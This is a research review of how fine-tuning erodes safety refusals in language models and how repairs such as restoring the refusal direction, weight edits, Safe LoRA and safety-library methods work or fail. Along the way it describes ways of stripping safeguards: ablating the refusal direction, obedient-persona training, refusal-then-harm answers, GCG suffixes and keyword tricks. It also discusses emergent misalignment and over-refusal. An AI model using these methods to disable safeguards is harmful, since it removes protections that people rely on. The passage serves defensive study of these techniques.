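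On the shallow-alignment view, a single safety example only has to make the first word of a refusal likely again. The damaged model gives that word a low probability, so its gradient is large, and a few updates could be enough. An attack in *Safety at One Shot* challenges this view. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. This raised Llama-3.1's attack success rate to 96.4%, but a single safety example still brought it down to 0.0%. The damaged model already began with a refusal, so the repair must have changed what came next, perhaps by teaching the model to stop after two short sentences.

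*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a similar failure. After harmful fine-tuning on the CyberStrike dataset, the model assigned at least a 90% probability to opening with a refusal on 32 test requests, but it went on to produce harmful content on 22 of them. Some refusal behavior had survived, but restoring refusal openings could hardly have repaired the model, because it was already likely to produce them on these requests.

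The persona-shift explanation is also consistent with fast recovery, because a single refusal may be enough to make the assistant character likely again. About 120 harmless examples similarly restored OpenAI's misaligned GPT-4o. *Safety at One Shot* includes damage that looks like a change of character. Training on the "absolutely obedient agent" persona raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1 to 84.5%, and training on the usual example about security checks returned it to 0.0%. That example contains both a refusal and a sign of the assistant's character, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered the rate. Training on a single honest answer to a harmless question could help separate the two, because it would show the character without the refusal.

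## Whether different kinds of damage respond to different repairs

Training on a single refusal restored refusals in models that had lost them through harmful examples, harmless data or playing an obedient character. Because this repair worked in all three cases, it can't show whether the damage was the same in each. To find out, we need repairs that work on some models and fail on others. If those reveal several kinds of damage, each of the three explanations could be right about a different kind.

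When a repair fails on a model, the damage might be of a different kind or just a worse case of the same kind. It is better evidence of two kinds of damage if one repair works better on model A than on model B, while another works better on B than on A. If the models differed only in severity, both repairs should work less well on the more damaged one.

### The refusal direction and how to restore it

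Several selective repairs use the refusal direction. To find it, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* takes a chat model's activations at one layer and token position and subtracts one average from another:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

Removing r from the activations at every layer and token made chat models answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests.

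To restore the direction in a damaged model, scale r to length 1 and call the result v. Let a be the damaged model's position along v for some request, and a₀ the original model's position for the same request. The repair is

h ← h + λ(a₀ − a)v,

where h is the damaged model's activation and λ sets the strength. If a₀ is 6 and a is 1, a λ of 1 adds 5 units of v. If the two models already agree, it adds nothing. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every answer, whereas this method puts back only what a particular request has lost. It needs the original model's activations for every request, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for everyday repair.

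### Three ways to lose refusal

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tested this repair on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made three unsafe versions of each model. They trained the first to imitate harmful answers, using supervised learning, and the second with reinforcement learning that rewarded its own harmful answers. They made the third without any training, by editing the weights to remove the refusal direction. All three versions scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness on two sets of harmful requests.

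Kabir and Tiganj tried the repair at different layers and strengths and reported the best result. They also tested a reflection prompt, which tells the model to consider whether a request is unsafe before it answers. The last two columns show how this prompt changed the harmfulness score.

| Source of the damage | Restoring the refusal direction | Reflection prompt, Qwen | Reflection prompt, Llama |
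|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | strong repair | moderate drop | larger drop |
| Reinforcement learning | partial repair | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Supervised training on harmful answers | no repair | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

The strong repair after the weight edit is a useful check on the method because the cause of the damage was known. The edit removed the direction, and putting it back restored refusal.

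The models kept much more of their refusal signal after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, so there was less to restore. They also still judged, almost as strongly as the original models, that harmful requests broke safety rules and should be refused. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reinforcement learning left the models' recognition of harm largely intact and changed how they responded to it.

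The failure after supervised training shows that this push toward refusal doesn't repair every damaged model, so we can learn something about the damage when it succeeds. The result also depends on the model. After harmful supervised training, Lee and colleagues could fully repair OLMo with a single direction, but not Llama.

A repair can also fail when refusal is still present in the model. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction stopped small Qwen3 models from refusing but was not enough in models with 8 billion parameters or more. If refusal uses several directions, restoring one of them may achieve little, even when the others need only a small correction.

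### How far the contrast goes

Kabir and Tiganj call the reflection prompt's effect after supervised training "negligible" and say that these models have lost the internal knowledge that reflection draws on. That fits the Qwen results, where the prompt reduced harmfulness by 0.7 points after supervised training and by 4.0 after reinforcement learning, but not the Llama results, where the reductions were 2.4 and 2.3 points.

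In the Qwen results, restoring the direction worked better after the weight edit than after reinforcement learning, while the reverse was true of the reflection prompt. A difference in severity can't easily explain this. It looks as if the edited model lacked the refusal signal, while the model trained with reinforcement learning still had it but needed prompting to use it.

Supervised training, the kind of damage that most resembles ordinary safety erosion, shows no such crossover. In Qwen, this damage resisted both repairs, as we would expect if it were simply heavier. The loss of general abilities also suggests heavier damage. Supervised training cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 76.9% to 2.4%, while the other two versions stayed at about 77%. A model with that much damage may be unable to use a restored refusal signal.

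Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that supervised training used a learning rate 100 times as high as reinforcement learning did, and that the number of updates also differed. When they stopped supervised training earlier, the models complied with fewer harmful requests, so the researchers could not match the two methods on both harmfulness and general damage. They also trained each version only once, so another random seed might give a different ordering. They add that restoring one direction can't by itself establish whether a model's safety representations have survived.

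Whether the three methods make a model equally harmful depends on the test. On another collection of harmful requests, the original Llama complied 23.3% of the time, compared with 46.0% after supervised training, 77.6% after the weight edit and 80.7% after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also caused a separate problem that needed its own repair. The models claimed to have done things they could not do and made up information about things that don't exist. On a test of how often the models made up such information, Llama's error rate rose from 16.0% to 97.0%. Fifty more training steps that rewarded the model for admitting its limits lowered it to 2.0%, but the model still complied with 75.6% of harmful requests. In Qwen, the same training lowered the error rate only from 98.8% to 78.8%.

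### Equal harm, different damage

An older comparison comes closer to ordinary fine-tuning because both models went through supervised training. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples and another on the ten "Absolutely Obedient Agent" examples from Qi and colleagues (2023). Both copies then averaged about 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

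Their activations differed, however. Leong and colleagues took a simple classifier that separated harmful from harmless requests in the original model and applied it to both copies. In the copy trained on harmful examples, it worked in the middle layers but became much less accurate after about layer 19. In the obedient copy, it worked about as well as in the original in every layer.

Leong and colleagues started both copies' answers with words of refusal. The obedient copy almost always went on to produce harmful content, even though it still registered harm. The copy trained on harmful examples often did so too, but less consistently. Refusal openings worked much better in Guo and colleagues' models, which had been trained on harmless data.

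So restoring the opening words of a refusal can fail even when the model still recognizes harm. This suggests that the obedient examples changed more than the start of the answer, perhaps by making the model treat obedience as part of its role. Leong and colleagues did not test steering, which would show whether repairing the persona works when restoring the refusal opening does not.

### Writing the direction back into the weights

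A paper by Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, makes the repair permanent. It takes the original chat model's refusal direction r and edits one or two weight matrices in a single layer of the fine-tuned model:

W ← W + α r rᵀΠW.

Here Π keeps only the output directions that the matrix uses most on harmful requests, and α sets the strength. If the matrix used to output h, it now outputs

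h + α(rᵀΠh)r.

The size of the push depends on rᵀΠh, the refusal signal that the matrix still produces. With α = 0.1, a signal of 10 adds one unit of r, and a signal of 1 adds 0.1. The edit therefore amplifies a weakened signal but can't create a missing one. It should fail on a matrix from which someone has completely removed r, because rᵀΠh would be zero. Kabir and Tiganj's method worked best on that kind of damage, so two repairs that use the same direction can suit different models.

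Chhabra and colleagues applied the edit to five public models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table gives attack success rates before and after the edit. GCG is an automated attack that adds a string of text to a harmful request.

| Model and field | Plain harmful requests | With GCG | Harmful requests in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
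| Llama-2-7B, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

Only the Gemma finance model had lost much of its ability to refuse plain harmful requests. In the other four models, safety improved against attacks and in specialized fields. The comparison leaves out the original chat models, which may have been vulnerable to the same attacks, so some of these gains may be new safety rather than restored safety.

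Chhabra and colleagues also looked for the source of the damage in the medical Llama model. At the layer they edited, the refusal signal was about a quarter weaker than in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from earlier layers passing on a weaker signal, rather than from changes to the edited layer's own weights. The edit compensated for the loss without repairing the earlier layers, so its success doesn't show that the damage was in the layer it changed.

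Fine-tuning had also changed the layer where the refusal direction worked best, from 14 to 13 in the medical Llama model and from 31 to 21 in the medical Gemma model. In a simpler version of the edit, without Π, the original direction cut GCG's success rate in the medical Llama model from 31% to 4% at the new layer, but only to 20% at the old one. So a repair can use the right direction and still do poorly because it is applied at the wrong layer. The fine-tuned model's own refusal direction cut the rate only to 25%, even at the new layer. Chhabra and colleagues didn't test a random direction, so it isn't clear how much another edit of the same size would have helped.

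### Whether emergent misalignment is eroded alignment

Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment is a kind of safety erosion or something else. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that models trained on insecure code typically still refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. The two kinds of training therefore caused mostly different damage, and a repair that only restores refusals would do little for a model that already refuses.

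In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that emergent misalignment is nevertheless erosion, meaning that training on insecure code wears away what chat training added and the base model's behavior returns. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. The base and misaligned models assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the chat model assigned it a much lower one.

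Giordani then defined an alignment direction as the chat model's average activations on insecure code minus the base model's. Along this direction, the misaligned model's activations were close to the chat model's in early layers but moved toward the base model's in deeper layers.

This shows that the misaligned model lost some of what chat training had added, but not that it became like the base model. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the chat model at (1, 0) and the misaligned model at (0.5, 3). Along the alignment direction, which is the first coordinate, the misaligned model has moved halfway back toward the base model. But it is about three times as far from the base model as the chat model is, because most of its movement was in another direction.

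Giordani also compared the gradients from two datasets with identical insecure code, in one of which the user asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Gradients from the two datasets often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, which Giordani takes as a sign that the model learns from the intent behind the code. But Giordani subtracted the average gradient before comparing them, which can make similar gradients look opposed. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Giordani does not claim that the gradients prove erosion, and sensitivity to intent would also fit the persona-shift explanation.

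Misaligned models partly resemble their base models, but they don't appear to have simply gone back to being them. If they had, they should answer the same questions badly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared their scores question by question. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, all seven misaligned models scored significantly differently from their base models. The average correlation was 0.30, so the base model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation.

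*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives the erosion view some support. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment during training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60, as we would expect if the training wore away existing alignment. The paper cautions that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, and a model with a high starting score also has more room to drop.

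The best evidence against a pure erosion account comes from models with little or no alignment to lose. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI induced misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had no refusal training, though it had still learned to be a helpful assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had received no chat training. It often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code.

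Betley and colleagues urge caution about the exact rates. The base model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task. An answer that displays a pop-up inviting the user to join a cult could count as either insecure code or a misaligned opinion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* avoided this problem by asking models to complete sentences. Two base models became misaligned, but each in only one of two runs.

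These results show that emergent misalignment doesn't require earlier alignment. They fit the persona-shift explanation, in which the bad characters come from pretraining. Erosion may still contribute in chat models, but the evidence is mixed. In DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment by 3.1 and 4.4 points out of 10 in two runs of the chat model, and by 1.3 and 2.3 points in the base model. In Betley and colleagues' Qwen models, the base model was more misaligned than the chat model.

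Both changes can happen together. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on bad advice, features for bad characters grew stronger and those for safety grew weaker. They also trained models on web documents about villains and domination, which had strongly activated the bad features. These documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but questions and answers made from the same content did. Apparently a model has to be trained to answer as a villain, not just to read about villains.

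Good examples quickly repair emergent misalignment, but this repair may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless examples. The model then gave misaligned answers to standard questions only 0.1% of the time. When a system prompt about coding made the context resemble the original bad training, misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. The good examples had suppressed the bad character in most contexts without removing its link to code. If the only damage had been lost alignment, we would expect the repair to work about equally well in both contexts.

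### How harmless data can teach a model to stop refusing

Most harmless datasets contain neither a bad character nor a harmful answer, so the damage they cause needs another explanation. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that chat models wrongly refuse some harmless requests, for example because the wording sounds dangerous. Training a model to answer these requests teaches it to replace a refusal with an answer, and it may then do the same with harmful requests.

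To test this, they added alarming keywords to harmless instructions and kept the original harmless answers. They measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused these instructions before training and how often it complied with harmful requests afterward.

| Keywords added | Refusals before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| One, scattered | 33% | 11% |
| Two, scattered | 43% | 32% |
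| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |
| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |

The last two rows have the same keywords and answers and almost the same starting refusal rate, but the damage differed fourteenfold. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. When the alarming words always come at the end, the model can learn to ignore them there without changing the rest of its refusal behavior. When the words can appear anywhere, the easiest solution is to refuse less in general. Each result comes from one training run, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

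This is a problem for the simplest version of the shallow-alignment explanation. Training had to turn about the same share of refusal openings into answers in both cases, so the damage must depend on which cues the model uses to make that change, as well as on how much the first words have to change. Interference could account for the difference if scattered keywords change weights used for refusal in general, while keywords at the end change weights that respond to their position.

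Wang, Hu and colleagues rewrote whole instructions to sound more like ones a model would refuse. The more often the model refused them at first, the more harmful it became after training on them. They made four versions of the same 100 examples, which the model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training on each version, its harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. In a related run, its refusal rate on ordinary harmless instructions rose only from 3.0% to 3.5%, so the model had not just stopped refusing everything.

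They also compared weight updates to see whether this training resembled harmful training. Across all the value matrices in the attention layers, the updates from the rewritten and original instructions had a similarity of 0.62. Similarity to the updates from two harmful datasets was 0.30 and 0.14 for the rewritten instructions, and 0.29 and 0.11 for the originals. The gap between rewritten and original instructions widened only among the 5% of weights where their updates differed most. These results give little sign that harmless data does its damage by producing updates that closely resemble harmful ones.

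This mechanism probably doesn't explain most accidental safety erosion, because ordinary datasets contain few requests that a chat model refuses. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three models on unmodified Alpaca data, and all three scored between 1.00 and 1.13 for harmfulness on one standard test. But Guo and colleagues saw severe damage after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, which suggests that large weight changes can erode safety even when the data contain almost no requests that the model would refuse. Restoring the refusal direction in models damaged in each way would help to show whether the damage is the same. If training on refusable requests mainly weakens a general refusal signal, the repair should work well after that training and less well where full fine-tuning has also damaged other abilities.

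## Whether a repaired model is safe or only refuses more

How researchers score a model's answers affects which repairs seem to work, and on which models. A repaired model's refusal rate and its safety can each increase without the other. Researchers use four kinds of test, and a repair can pass one and fail another.

### Refusals, harm, harmless requests and skill

The easiest test to run counts refusal phrases in the answers to harmful requests. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of repairs to small models that had lost some of their layers, checked such a rule against a person's labels for 240 answers. The rule matched the labels on 92% of the answers and found 88% of the refusals that the person had marked. But if a repair starts every answer with "I'm sorry", the rule will count every answer as a refusal, whatever the model writes next.

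The rule can also overlook safe answers. When Lee and colleagues froze the first 21 of OLMo-2-13B's 40 layers during harmful fine-tuning, the model afterward refused at most 1% of harmful requests, no better than without freezing. Yet Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated 23% to 63% of its answers unsafe, compared with 89% to 95% without freezing. Counting refusals would therefore miss the partial protection that Llama Guard's ratings show. Across six models, the share of answers that were safe but contained no recognizable refusal rose from 7% to 30% with freezing. About two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

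The second test, a judge's rating of harm, can lead to a different conclusion from a refusal count about whether a treatment helped. Wang, Hu and colleagues diluted their 1,000 rewritten instructions, which teach a model to stop refusing, with 2,000 dialogue summaries. The attack success rate, based on refusal phrases, rose from 94% to 96%, while the average harm rating fell from 2.47 to 1.90 out of 5.

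Harmless requests, which reveal over-refusal, are the third test, and performance on the newly learned task is the fourth.

### Choosing models by the skill they learned

Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to decide how many passes to make over the data and which layers to adapt. Developers normally choose whatever gives the best results on the new task, but safety researchers often choose arbitrarily. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety studies should also select models by how well they perform the task. Otherwise, researchers may measure and repair damage in models that nobody would use.

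The researchers trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder science questions (Science10k), multiple-choice school science (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings and tested the model after each of five passes through the training data. The safety test had 1,840 harmful requests from four collections, with Llama Guard as the main judge. They also used another language model, GPT-2, to measure how unpredictable the answers were, because very unpredictable text is often incoherent.

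Harm generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell, while accuracy mostly kept rising. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, harm after five passes was about the same as before fine-tuning. A study that stopped after one pass could therefore find damage that further training would have removed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered.

They then compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA. For LoRA, they chose the most accurate version of each model. For Safe LoRA, they chose both the most accurate version and the safest one. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the share of harmful answers.

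| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen-8B, mathematics | 44.4%, 6.8% | 76.8%, 7.0% | 81.6%, 5.9% | 71.0%, 5.1% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |
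| Qwen-4B, ARC | 78.2%, 27.0% | 86.9%, 48.7% | 85.9%, 5.8% | 84.8%, 4.5% |

The study covers 16 combinations of model and task. The safest version of Safe LoRA was less harmful than LoRA in 15 of them, but the most accurate version was less harmful in only 11, in one case by just 0.02 points. On Science10k, the most accurate Safe LoRA versions of both 8-billion-parameter models were worse at the task than LoRA and more harmful. The comparison with the safest version is also unfair to LoRA, because picking the lowest of 20 harm scores would make any method look safer, and LoRA had no version picked that way.

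The choice of version also affects what we conclude about the repair, even when the method and task are the same. In Llama-8B, the safest version kept only 17% of the gain in mathematics, which might suggest that the projection had mostly deleted the weight update. The most accurate version kept 97% of the gain and was still less harmful than the original model, which looks like a selective repair.

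Some of the gain in mathematics may come only from a change in how the model formats its answers. Djuhera and colleagues measured 73.8% for a Llama model of the same size before fine-tuning, far above the 45.9% here, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may have missed correct answers in an unexpected format. If so, a repair could seem to remove a skill when it only changed how the answers are formatted.

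Qwen-4B's result on ARC is the largest apparent repair in the table, but the damage may not have been a loss of safety. The correct answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and models trained on this task often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so part of the drop from 48.7% to 5.8% may have come from making the model write sentences again.

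The result also depended on which collection of harmful requests was used. After training on mathematics, Llama-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. The direction of change could also depend on the judge. Between the first and fifth passes of training the smallest Llama model on Alpaca, harm fell according to Llama Guard, but compliance with harmful requests rose according to a second judge.

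### Many repairs on the same damaged models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only one safety method. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a library that runs dozens of repair and prevention methods in one workflow, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They damaged four chat models with one pass of LoRA training on harmless data from up to five fields, which gave 16 damaged models. Their main score is the average refusal rate over seven collections of harmful requests.

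Refusals fell in 15 of the 16, but by very different amounts. Training on code lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, while Qwen3-4B's fell by only 0.3 points.

The next table compares three methods. Task arithmetic adds the weight change from a separate round of safety training to the damaged model. SafeGrad reruns the fine-tuning with a safety constraint, so it prevents the damage rather than repairing it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the damaged model to make harmful answers less likely.

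| Model and training data | Original | Damaged | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic did best after mathematics training and worst in the other rows. This may be because adding a fixed amount of safety training can make up for a small loss but not a large one, which is a simpler explanation than different kinds of damage. Each result comes from a single run.

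Nine of the 12 treated models refused more than the original. Whether the extra refusals are appropriate depends on how the models treat harmless requests. SafeTune includes a separate test, not counted in the average, of 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming. Seth and colleagues report no results from it, so the table can't show which method made the models safest.

Tests of skill exposed one complete failure. A method called SCRUB reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics to zero, which the refusal scores alone would not have shown.

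Some models' refusal rates differed sharply between collections of harmful requests. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Both the requests and the scoring differ. SafeTune uses a trained judge for HarmBench, while for AdvBench it checks whether the answer begins with a refusal phrase. A model that had learned to give safe answers in a doctor's style could therefore pass on HarmBench and fail on AdvBench. Scoring only the opening also favors the shallow-alignment explanation, because any change in the first words counts as a change in safety.

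In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations and tried three repairs, each at a strength chosen for that repair.

| Model | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
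| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

RESTA slightly improved safety on HarmBench but reduced it further on AdvBench. Task arithmetic and SafeMERGE tied on HarmBench and differed only in the other two columns. The strength of the repair mattered even more. At full strength, task arithmetic left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and lowered its medical score to 20.7%, so a failed repair may only mean that the researchers applied it too strongly.

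General safety tests can also miss most of the damage. Seth and colleagues trained another model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on requests that invited unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited a protected trait such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A repair raised the refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests to 93.5%, above the original rate, but 91.7% of the lending answers still cited a protected trait. The lending percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 requests, in which case the repair reduced the number of such answers by one.

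### A perfect score from a model that refuses too much

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a model that had a perfect safety score but refused most harmless requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse the harmless instructions that they had rewritten to provoke refusals. One version learned a single fixed refusal, and another learned 154 different ones.

| Training | Attack success | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 | Harmless instructions refused |
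|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.01 | 3.0% |
| One fixed refusal | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 154 different refusals | 0% | 1.00 | 66.5% |

This model had not lost its safety beforehand, but the same training could serve as a repair. Suppose someone used it on a damaged model, got these scores and published only the attack success rate. Supporters of the interference explanation could claim that the training had pushed the weights back along the safety directions. On the shallow-alignment view, the training would seem to have restored the refusal opening, the only thing the model had lost. Supporters of the persona-shift explanation could say that the model had returned to its careful assistant persona.

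All three claims depend on the repair restoring the original behavior, and it did not. The original model refused about 99% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, a gap of 96 points. After repair with 154 refusals the gap is 33.5 points, and with the fixed refusal it is zero. The model had learned to refuse without learning which requests to refuse. The harm judge could not reveal this, because a refusal is never harmful.

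Wang, Hu and colleagues' own theory predicted that training on refusals would not reduce safety, and the result matched. But they did not count it as support, because a model that refuses indiscriminately would pass the safety test whether or not the theory was true. The problem also arises in real repairs. One repair that Lee and colleagues tested produced a model that refused 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of harmless ones.

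A repair that causes over-refusal may still have restored the right mechanism, but too strongly. Researchers can check this by reducing the repair's strength. If the model stops refusing harmless requests well before it starts complying with harmful ones, it can still tell the two apart.

Small differences in the refusals used for training can change how many harmless questions a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on the same requests and varied only the wording of the safe answers. When these answers combined a stock refusal with an explanation, the model complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and answered 39% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. With the explanation alone, it still complied with 2% of the harmful requests but answered 71% of the harmless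 questions. On a second set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6%, so removing the stock refusal may have made the model slightly less safe. These models were learning safety for the first time, but a repair that trains on stock refusals could also make a model refuse more harmless questions.

### The minimum evidence for a claim about cause

Before a repair can count as evidence about why safety was lost, researchers need at least these measurements:

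1. Judged harm and counted refusals, reported separately, on at least two collections of harmful requests that played no part in making the repair.
2. Refusals of harmless requests, both ordinary ones and ones that sound harmful.
3. Performance on the new task, and a check that the answers to the safety requests are coherent.
4. All of these scores for the original model, the damaged model, the repaired model and a matched control.

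Researchers should also use the same rule to choose the strength and version of both the repair and its control. Otherwise, the repair may outperform the control only because they searched harder for good repair settings.

To learn why safety was lost, it is better to compare a repaired model's scores with the original model's than with perfect scores. The original Qwen model in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. One repair, which included safety data, reproduced both behaviors. Another left the model refusing only 6% of harmless requests, but also only 50% of unsafe ones. The first repair restored the original behavior more closely, though many users would find its refusals of harmless requests annoying.

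Few studies report everything on this list. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* comes closer than most by testing general and specialized safety, false refusals, knowledge of the field and general ability. It reports almost no increase in false refusals, so blanket refusal is unlikely to explain the repair's success. However, it lacks the original models' scores and a matched control.
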